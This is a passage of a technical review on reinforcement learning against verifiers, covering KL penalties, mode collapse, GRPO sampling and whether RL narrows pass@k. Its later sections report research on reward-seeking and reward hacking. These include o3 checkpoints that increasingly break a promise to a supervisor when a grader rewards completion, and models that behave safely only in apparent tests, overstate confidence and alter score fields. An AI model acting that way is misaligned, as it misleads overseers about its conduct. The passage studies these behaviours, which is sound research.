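KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the pass rates + μ · KL among passing answers + (1 − μ) · KL among failing answers

When the pass rate is at or above p, the first part is at most −ln p, and the other two are zero for both ideal methods. If a developer measures 9 nats on this prompt, at least 4.4 of them come from changes among answers with the same score. Those changes may be only stylistic, but they do not improve the verifier's score.

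Even with a KL penalty, training may not end near the filtered model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the reference policy produces three passing answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A varied policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the three answers in their original proportions. A concentrated policy passes 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. The concentrated policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher on the penalized objective only when β is below about 0.064. If a network cannot be as varied as the first policy while passing as often as the second, lowering β pushes it towards the concentrated policy.

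One way to avoid this is to fine-tune the model on a large sample of passing answers. Like fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, this penalizes the model for giving low probability to any answer in the sample.

### Why common solutions grow faster

When several solutions earn the same reward, the learning dynamics determine which ones remain likely. In the softmax policy from the section on training, a gradient step changes each answer's score in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − mean reward). The second factor is the same for any two passing answers, so the score of the more common one rises more.

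Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting rule for the log-ratio of two outcomes i and j:

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current mean. If i and j both pass and i is more likely, the right side is positive. The ratio grows, which makes i gain even faster relative to j.

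Suppose a model gives a common correct solution 20% of the time, a rare correct one 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Following the exact gradient without a penalty gives these results.

| Pass rate | Common solution | Rare solution | Rare solution under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (start) | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 58% | 50.9% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9% | 19.8% |
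| 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6% | 20.0% |

The tilt keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. Gradient training raises it to about 51 to 1 by the time the pass rate is 99%, and the rare solution ends up less likely than at the start, although the verifier never penalized it.

Sinha and colleagues say the collapse is inevitable under expected-reward maximization, regardless of the optimization algorithm. That seems too strong. The gradient shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%, so in this example going from 99% to 99.9% takes more than seven times as long as reaching 99%. The natural gradient measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. It instead changes the log-ratio between two solutions at a rate of r_i − r_j, so solutions with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

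It is also hard to predict whether this feedback favors exploits. In the coding example, honest answers are 100 times as common as exploits, so training should favor them if all answers of the same kind shared one score. But the honest 1% might consist of 1,000 programs with a probability of 0.001% each, while the exploit is a single short program with a probability of 0.01%. If each program had its own score, the exploit's score would at first rise ten times as fast as that of any honest program. Real networks fall between these cases, because an update on one program also affects similar ones.

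As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In theory, probabilities then settle in proportion to reward, so equally good outcomes become equally likely. In practice, they estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. They report that this raised scores on HypoSpace, which tests whether a model can find many different valid solutions, from 16.0% to 43.9% on causal problems, from 26.9% to 90.0% on 3D problems and from 9.5% to 60.7% on Boolean problems.

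The method needs a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome. If every text counted as a different outcome, each would have the same frequency in its group, and the correction would have no effect.

### Rare solutions in small groups

Real training also estimates the gradient from only a few answers. A solution with probability 0.001 appears in 0.8% of groups of eight answers. In the other groups it gets no direct reward, however good it is.

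Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update happens without a given set of correct solutions. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all answers pass or all fail. With pass rate μ, rare solutions of total probability τ and group size N, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures but none of the rare solutions is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

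For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, this gives the last column below.

| Group size | Rare solution appears | Update happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and very large groups usually contain the rare solution. Most developers can afford groups between these sizes, and nearly every update from those groups misses the rare solution.

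A solution can also lose probability when it isn't sampled for an update. In the simplified policy that Plyusov and colleagues analyze, a group of samples with positive total reward lowers the score of every answer outside the group, whether correct or not. Raising the probability of the sampled correct answers takes further probability from the rest. The total probability of correct answers can therefore rise while the probability of the unsampled correct ones falls.

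When a group happens to contain the rare solution, the update strongly reinforces it. In a simple unbiased algorithm, these occasional large updates make the average update over many possible runs equal to the exact gradient. But in any one run, the solution can still be lost by chance, much as a harmless gene variant can disappear from a small population.

Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct answers lost probability to a small subset of them. With 131,072 samples per group, almost no correct answers lost probability this way.

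The F-GRPO method multiplies each group's update by (1 − group pass rate)^γ. At γ = 1, a group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.125, and a group with one gets 0.875. This reduces training on prompts where the model already succeeds, since further updates there would mostly reinforce its usual solutions. Tests on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight measured pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 sampled answers is correct. Adding the weighting to GRPO raised the average on maths problems from 64.1% to 70.3%, and adding it to each of two related algorithms, DAPO and CISPO, raised the average by about three percentage points.

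### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Papers disagree on this question, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularization prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does. But that probability can be tiny. In the earlier example with three answers, the tilted policy at β = 0.1 satisfies the theorem even though it returns C 99.98% of the time and A about three times in 100 million.

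GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself usually asks for a narrow distribution. They compare two answers under the tilt:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

When β is small, slight differences in reward have a large effect on the policy. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. When the rewards are equal, as is common with verifiers, the ratio stays the same as in the reference policy, so weakening the penalty cannot make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other.

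Both results are correct. The optimal policy keeps every answer possible, but it need not keep them common enough to show up in practice.

When all passing answers get exactly the same reward, though, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's imbalance among them without making it worse, and no passing answer becomes less likely than before. "Collapse" is therefore a misleading word for this change. If a trained model produces correct answers less often than the original on the same prompt, even with many samples, the cause must be something other than the pass/fail tilt, such as the learning dynamics or a network that cannot represent the tilt.

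GX-Chen and colleagues change the target with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Setting the ratio above to 1 gives the reward difference that makes two answers equally likely:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · ln(π_ref(y₂)/π_ref(y₁))

MARA picks a good answer with a high reference probability as an anchor. It then raises the reward of each rarer good answer by β times the natural log of how many times rarer that answer is than the anchor. At β = 0.1, an answer 100 times rarer gets a bonus of 0.46. Bad answers keep their original rewards. The new optimum gives all good answers equal probability. In experiments on language models and on a model that designs molecules, GX-Chen and colleagues found more varied outputs with no loss of quality.

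But MARA treats any answer that passes the verifier as good, so it can also promote exploits. If the coding problem has one honest answer with probability 1% and one exploit with probability 0.01%, the filtered model produces the exploit about 1% of the time, while MARA's target produces it half the time. If there are instead 1,000 equally likely honest programs, MARA's target reduces the exploit's share to about 0.1%. Dividing rewards by outcome frequency has the same weakness. The reference policy's uneven probabilities reduce variety, but they also indicate which passing answers are normal.

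*SAGE*, a method presented in 2026, keeps a KL penalty but adjusts the reference policy using signals such as the model's uncertainty while it reasons. The paper argues that the usual penalty concentrates learning on the model's dominant ways of reasoning, but that removing it can let the model exploit flaws in the reward.

### From answers to habits

So far, we have considered each prompt separately. But training changes weights that all prompts share, so it can also strengthen a behavior that earns reward on many of them.

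If a kind of exploit appears in 0.01% of the reference model's answers, a training run that draws a million answers will sample it about 100 times. On a problem that the model otherwise fails, the exploit will usually be the only passing answer in its group. In a group of eight, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each passing answer when seven of the eight pass. If the exploit also works on other problems, these updates may make it more likely there too.

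Researchers have borrowed from evolutionary biology to describe how such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In RL, reward plays the part of reproductive success. The exponential tilt has a simple version of this rule. For any trait s that can be measured in an answer,

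d E[s] / d(1/β) = Cov(s, r)

A trait that accompanies high reward becomes more common even if it contributes nothing to the reward. With a pass/fail verifier, the tilt cannot raise the trait's frequency on any one prompt above its frequency among passing answers. If 30% of passing answers and 10% of failing ones contain a needless disclaimer, the disclaimer's frequency can approach 30% but not exceed it.

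*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the Price equation in a setting where reward depended on a hidden measure of quality and traits were only correlated with that quality. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait could not spread if no answer displayed it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to identify which pressures produce misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of training against the traits themselves.

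One trait that might spread across many tasks is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. More varied training could favor it. Suppose there are 1,000 training environments, each with its own useful trick. In each environment, the model tries the trick 1% of the time and reward-seeking 0.01% of the time. Within any one environment, the trick gets 100 times as much reinforcement. But if all the environments strengthen the same reward-seeking habit, its total initial reinforcement is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that each trick receives.

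*Physics of RL*, a forum post, studies this in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to dominate, and this threshold was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Both calculations assume that a network learns reward-seeking as one habit shared across environments. If it learns a separate version in each environment, the advantage disappears.

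### Does RL make models seek reward?

Behavior alone usually can't show whether a model is aiming to satisfy the user or the grader, because both aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, whatever its motive. The preferences need to conflict because a helpful model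 told only that graders like a style might assume that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from the RL training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They used three neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's style against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The model's average preference for the grader's style across 14 coding evaluations grew between the early and late checkpoints. Its preferences between the other authorities changed little, so it had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

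They also used documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other they swap preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
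|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because on the early checkpoint both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

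Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the change. They also checked the method on models trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly showed a model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. Results were clearer for models trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points after such training and 2 before.

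Best-of-n could not have produced the change in o3. It would return more of whatever a grader scored highly while that grader was in use, but it would not change how the model responds to beliefs about graders. Neither the n-fold cap nor the limit of −ln p for a training prompt restricts how a trained model behaves on a new task, such as the one with the promise.

It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training against verifiers, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ. If the toy models are right, the variety of training tasks could matter, and experiments could test this by changing the variety while keeping compute fixed.

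There is more direct evidence that models learn specific shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models learned, for example, to behave safely only when a situation resembled a test, to overstate their confidence and to alter an exposed score field. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

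## Does RL narrow what a model can produce?

Training against a verifier often narrows what a small open model can produce. The trained model solves more problems on the first attempt, but the original model often solves more when both get enough attempts. Some training runs avoid this loss, and an exact tilt against a correct verifier could not cause it.

The concern that RL narrows a model's outputs predates training against verifiers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on preference training, including a study by Kirk and colleagues, first posted in 2023, which found that RLHF makes outputs less varied. A chatbot's users may not mind getting similar answers to the same question, but similar attempts at a hard maths problem tend to fail together, so a loss of variety can lead to fewer correct answers.

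### How researchers estimate pass@k

If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect verifier, so a model whose pass@k has fallen is a worse starting point for selection.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard unbiased estimator instead:

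1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k = 5, there are 252 groups and 56 of them have no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. Using 1 − (1 − 2/10)^5 instead would give 0.672.

When n equals k, the estimate for a single problem is either 1 or 0. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end of a curve is the share of problems solved at least once. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 63% chance of counting as solved in 256 attempts. This makes lists of which problems a model can solve unreliable, though averages over hundreds of problems are still fairly reliable.

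### What a crossing means

Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5%. RL raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to 0.1% on B. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| k | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 68.7% | 50.8% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 53.1% |
| 1,024 | >99.9% | 82.1% |

The two curves cross between k = 4 and k = 16. The trained model is better for a developer who wants a single answer, while the original is better for one who can check 64.

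The crossing shows that correct answers to some problems have become much rarer. It doesn't prove that the trained model can no longer solve B, since it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. Pass@k at large k is also insensitive to changes on easier problems, since a fall in the success rate from 50% to 5% has almost no effect on pass@256.

### Fewer wordings, methods or problems

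"Narrowing" can mean that a model phrases its answers in fewer ways, uses fewer methods, or solves fewer problems. These losses don't always occur together.

Entropy, the usual measure of variety in wording, is high when the next token is hard to predict. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.47 for the original model and 0.22 for the RL-trained model at the same sampling temperature. They then raised the trained model's temperature until the entropies matched. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

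Token entropy can also fail to reveal a loss of solution methods, because a model can settle on one method and still phrase it in many ways. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical paper on RL with verifiable rewards, gives a simulated example in which the entropy over solution strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy over tokens rises from 6.85 to 7.27.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a task in which they could count the different methods a model uses. The model has to find a path to a target in a graph where several routes work, each with a theme such as birds or fruit. They counted the themes in 64 answers to measure how many routes the model used. Qwen3-1.7B used relatively few after GRPO training, and adding a bonus for taking a different route from the other answers in the group raised the number significantly. Only models that had learned several routes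 could solve a harder set of graphs in which some of the routes were cut.

Methods are harder to count in ordinary coding tasks. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) counts two programs as different if their syntax trees differ, although different trees can express the same algorithm. Three samples from a Qwen3-8B model trained to give one answer contained 2.09 different programs on average. A model trained to write three answers in a single response produced 2.98, and the average number of correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35. The increase in variety is unsurprising because the format reward required the three answers to be different, but the increase in correct programs is a real gain. The experiment doesn't show that single-answer RL caused the lower variety, because it has no matching count for repeated samples from the untrained model.

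Some indirect evidence suggests that RL mostly changes which path a solution takes. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) scored the same maths text with Qwen3-14B before and after RL. Half of the total change in log-probability came from the 5% of tokens where the original model's predictions were least certain, and 99.8% came from the least certain 50%. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because RL can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 100%.

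### Trained models that solve fewer problems

Yue and colleagues did the most influential study of the third kind of narrowing. On maths problems, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained by GRPO. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on all six benchmarks, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. They found the same pattern in code generation and visual reasoning.

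They also followed one GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training | Pass@256, training | Pass@1, test | Pass@256, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

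Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, of which the model solved about 58 fewer at the end of training than at the start. Most of the test-set gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. In a comparison of six algorithms that used the 150-step GRPO result, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ all matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on test problems. The crossing therefore depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

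Average scores don't show which problems each model solved. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23, and a GRPO-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the original had missed but failed on four that the original had solved.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found a smaller loss in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training with GRPO on programming contests raised pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, pass@128 fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. This run used the fraction of tests passed as the reward. When they instead rewarded only programs that passed every test, pass@1 on the contest problems fell to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%. That run scored below the original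 model at every k, so narrowing alone can't explain its result.

In Verma's test of Qwen3-14B on 30 problems, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points after RL, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The model solved 19 problems instead of 20 at pass@64, a difference that could easily be chance and is too small to support a strong conclusion. Verma acknowledges that the sample is small but considers the result decisive for this training setup and canceled a longer run because of it. It is more informative that the model still solved none of the ten problems it had failed before RL.

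### Lucky guesses and sampling settings

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. If the original model guesses more widely than the trained one, pass@k overstates the original model's relative ability.

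Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing favored the original model by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. When they removed the AIME problems that the original model could occasionally answer without reasoning, the curves looked similar on the remaining 18. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that guessing favored the original model. The crossing in code generation is stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

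Formatting affects pass@1, at the other end of the curve. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, not only the final one, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark. Part of the usual gain in pass@1 thus comes from learning to present answers in the format the checker accepts.

The sampling settings may also exaggerate narrowing. Both studies sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and used top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose one token starts a common method and another starts a rare one, and RL lowers the rare token's probability from 30% to 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, these probabilities become about 20% and 2.5%. The cutoff then keeps the rare token in the original model but removes it in the trained one, even though the trained policy still gives it a 10% chance.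 Yue and colleagues' experiment with higher temperatures suggests that the sampling settings don't explain all of the narrowing, but tests at a temperature of 1 without a cutoff would measure the policy itself.

### Trained models that solve new problems

Average pass@k can fall even when a model gains new abilities. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems and tracked the test problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved some of these, mostly early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that the original model could solve.

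Some of these apparent gains and losses must be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 0.2%, there is a 24% probability that it fails all 256 attempts in one test and solves the problem in the next. Chen and colleagues analyze this noise separately, but their training experiment provides better evidence. When they trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

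This result is surprising because such groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Training lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers, which raises the probability of other answers, some of them correct. Standard GRPO learns nothing from these groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this lack of signal is why ordinary RL stays within the original model's limits, and that a curriculum can get past them.

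Longer and more varied training may also help. Tomihari and Sato cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RL in which trained models beat their original models even on broad pass@k tests. According to Verma, ProRL trains for more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference policy. Verma says the Qwen3-14B result doesn't rule out such gains. ProRL's results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because a long run on 2,000 olympiad problems is very different from a long run on many kinds of task.

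Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, expands the set of problems a model can solve more reliably than RL does. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above its original model's at every k tested. The stronger model supplies solutions that the smaller one would rarely or never have sampled.

The language models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier companies rarely release their models from before RL, so outsiders usually can't compare them with the versions after RL. Frontier training probably uses far more compute and a wider range of tasks, so the narrowing in small models is weak evidence about what frontier models can do. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could produce new abilities.

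### Does rewarding correct answers do more than sharpen?

Sharpening makes the answers a model already favors more likely, without using any information about which are correct. If RL only sharpens, a method that never checks answers should work as well. Tomihari and Sato cite experiments in which sampling from a sharpened version of the original model's distribution, without further training, matched or beat RL-trained models.

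Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by running the same RL algorithm with two rewards, one for correct answers and one equal to the original model's log-probability for the answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rewarding correct answers raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-3B from 58.3% to 66.9%. Two methods that sharpen the distribution without training did about as well. Power sampling reached 65.8%, and beam search, which looks for a highly probable answer, reached 69.2%.

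The results were different for a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, on harder competitions. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% / 45.6% | 27.6% / 40.0% | 9.4% / 21.1% |
| Correctness reward | 40.9% / 66.7% | 32.2% / 52.2% | 16.6% / 32.2% |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 35.4% / 60.0% | 28.5% / 53.3% | 13.6% / 30.0% |
| Sharpening, final checkpoint | 12.0% / 23.3% | 19.9% / 25.6% | 4.9% / 10.0% |

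The correctness reward gave the highest pass@1 on all three tests, and training with it was stable. Sharpening collapsed because each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability, so short answers tend to get higher rewards. When Mittal and colleagues trained on answers of a fixed length, most of the collapse disappeared.

These results support the claim that rewarding correct answers does more than sharpening. They are weaker evidence that it teaches new abilities, because the best sharpening checkpoint reached nearly the same pass@16, and a slightly higher one on AIME 2025, without any reward for correctness. Training limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so part of each gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

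The tests also stop at k = 16, which is too early to rule out the base model overtaking the trained one at larger k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on Omni-MATH. According to Liu's figures from that paper, the trained model was ahead of the base model by 14.9 percentage points at k = 1, 10.4 at k = 16 and 3.0 at k = 64, but 0.8 behind at k = 256.

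### Why exact selection would not cause a crossing

As the previous section showed, the exact tilt with a pass/fail reward raises the success rate on every problem the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Pass@k therefore can't fall on any problem, for any k.

The same is true of a reward for partial success, such as the fraction of tests passed, if only fully correct answers get the maximum, because those answers then gain at least as much as any others. The guarantee holds only if the verifier measures the same kind of correctness as the evaluation and the samples come from the policy itself, without a top-p cutoff.

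If training makes a model lose the ability to solve some problems, it has therefore done something other than select among the model's answers to each prompt. Training never sampled or checked answers to unseen problems, so it is not guaranteed to improve results on them. Best-of-n would still have improved those results, because it selects again for each problem. The loss on Yue and colleagues' training problems is even clearer evidence, because the algorithm had sampled and checked answers to those problems.

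Liu's paper offers an explanation based on strategies that different prompts share. Suppose nine out of ten problems need algebra and the rest need geometry. The right strategy works half the time and the wrong one never does. The original model is equally likely to pick either strategy, so its success rate is 25% on every problem. If RL can change only the overall mix of strategies, it shifts the mix toward algebra, which earns nine times as much reward. When geometry's share has fallen to 0.25%, pass@1 has risen from 25% to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 93%.

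A model that could choose a strategy separately for each problem would avoid this conflict. It would use algebra where algebra works and geometry where geometry works, and it would solve half of all problems on the first attempt. Liu proves that if each prompt has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient, no success rate falls. A crossing therefore requires either that prompts share something or that the gradient contains some error, such as the sampling noise in small groups described in the previous section.

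*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* emphasizes that noise and argues that the losses fall mainly on boundary problems, where the original model's correct answers are rare. During training, the model can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples a correct one. It has little accuracy to lose on problems far beyond its reach, and it samples correct answers to easy problems from the start.

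Liu's further conclusion that RL can't expand what a model is able to solve doesn't follow for real networks, because the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates. Under that assumption, RL can move probability between strategies but can't make any strategy work better. The theorem that every gain must hurt some problem also requires sufficiently specialized strategies, for example ones that each solve certain problems no other strategy can. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, moving probability to it can improve performance on some problems without reducing it on any.

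Verma reports a larger loss that also seems to come from shared weights. Training all the weights of Qwen3-14B on maths improved its performance on that task, but its average AIME score in a separate thinking mode fell from 0.458 to 0.222. A version trained through a small set of added weights scored 0.467. The two runs also differed in numerical precision and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, per-prompt selection could not have produced such a fall.

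### Do changes to training reduce narrowing?

If the loss comes from how training divides its effort among prompts, changing that division should reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues argue that most of the effort goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost never all fail. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still changes weights that other problems use.

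The waste grows as training continues. In their main run, problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16% of the training batch to 64%. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They tested three remedies. One stops training early, and another skips problems the model answers correctly in at least six of eight attempts. The third, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates how much an update on each problem could still improve pass@k and skips problems where the estimate is small. Training for all the trained models in the table also gave correct answers less weight than wrong ones, which itself reduces narrowing. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

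| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| Full run, 20 passes | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| Stop after 5 passes | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| Skip mostly solved problems | 37.9% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

BBG matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 and kept most of the gain in pass@1. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

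Another remedy is to train for pass@k directly. The gradient of a problem's pass@k is the gradient of its success rate multiplied by

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

This factor is never negative, so on a single problem both objectives push the success rate in the same direction. They differ in how much weight they give each problem. At k = 256, the factor is 198 for a problem with a success rate of 0.1% and less than a billionth for one with a success rate of 10%. The choice of objective matters for pass@k because all prompts share the same model parameters, so improvement on one problem can come at the expense of another. This tradeoff would disappear if every prompt had its own policy.

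Bagirov and colleagues optimize max@k, the average highest reward among k answers, which equals pass@k when rewards are pass or fail. Their method considers every group of k answers within a larger sample. Each answer's credit is the sum of the best rewards in the groups that contain it, divided by the total number of groups. With four answers and k = 2, a single correct answer gets a credit of 1/2 and each wrong one gets 1/6. If three answers are correct, every pair contains a correct answer, so all four get 1/2 and the training signal disappears. They report gains of up to 3.7 percentage points in max@k over other training methods. F-GRPO, described in the previous section, also reduces training on mostly solved problems and raised pass@256.

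Changing the divergence is a more direct way to preserve answers. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), barely rises when the trained model drops one of the original model's rarer answers, while the reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), becomes large. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this reverse form and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average. They report that their method improved both pass@1 and pass@k on maths and writing database queries, and that it prevented forgetting on other tasks.

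The evidence on the ordinary KL penalty is mixed. Yue and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and found that pass@1 was similar to training without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a weight of 0.01. Pass@16 on MATH-500 was 88.7% with the penalty and 87.9% without it, while pass@1 was 64.0% with it and 66.9% without. The difference in pass@16 is too small to show that the penalty preserved variety.

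Together, these experiments support the view that narrowing comes from how training spreads updates across prompts, but they don't identify a single cause. Stopping training early recovered much of the lost pass@256 without changing the objective. Chen and colleagues also didn't hold KL from the original model equal across methods, so a remedy may preserve variety partly because it changes the model less.
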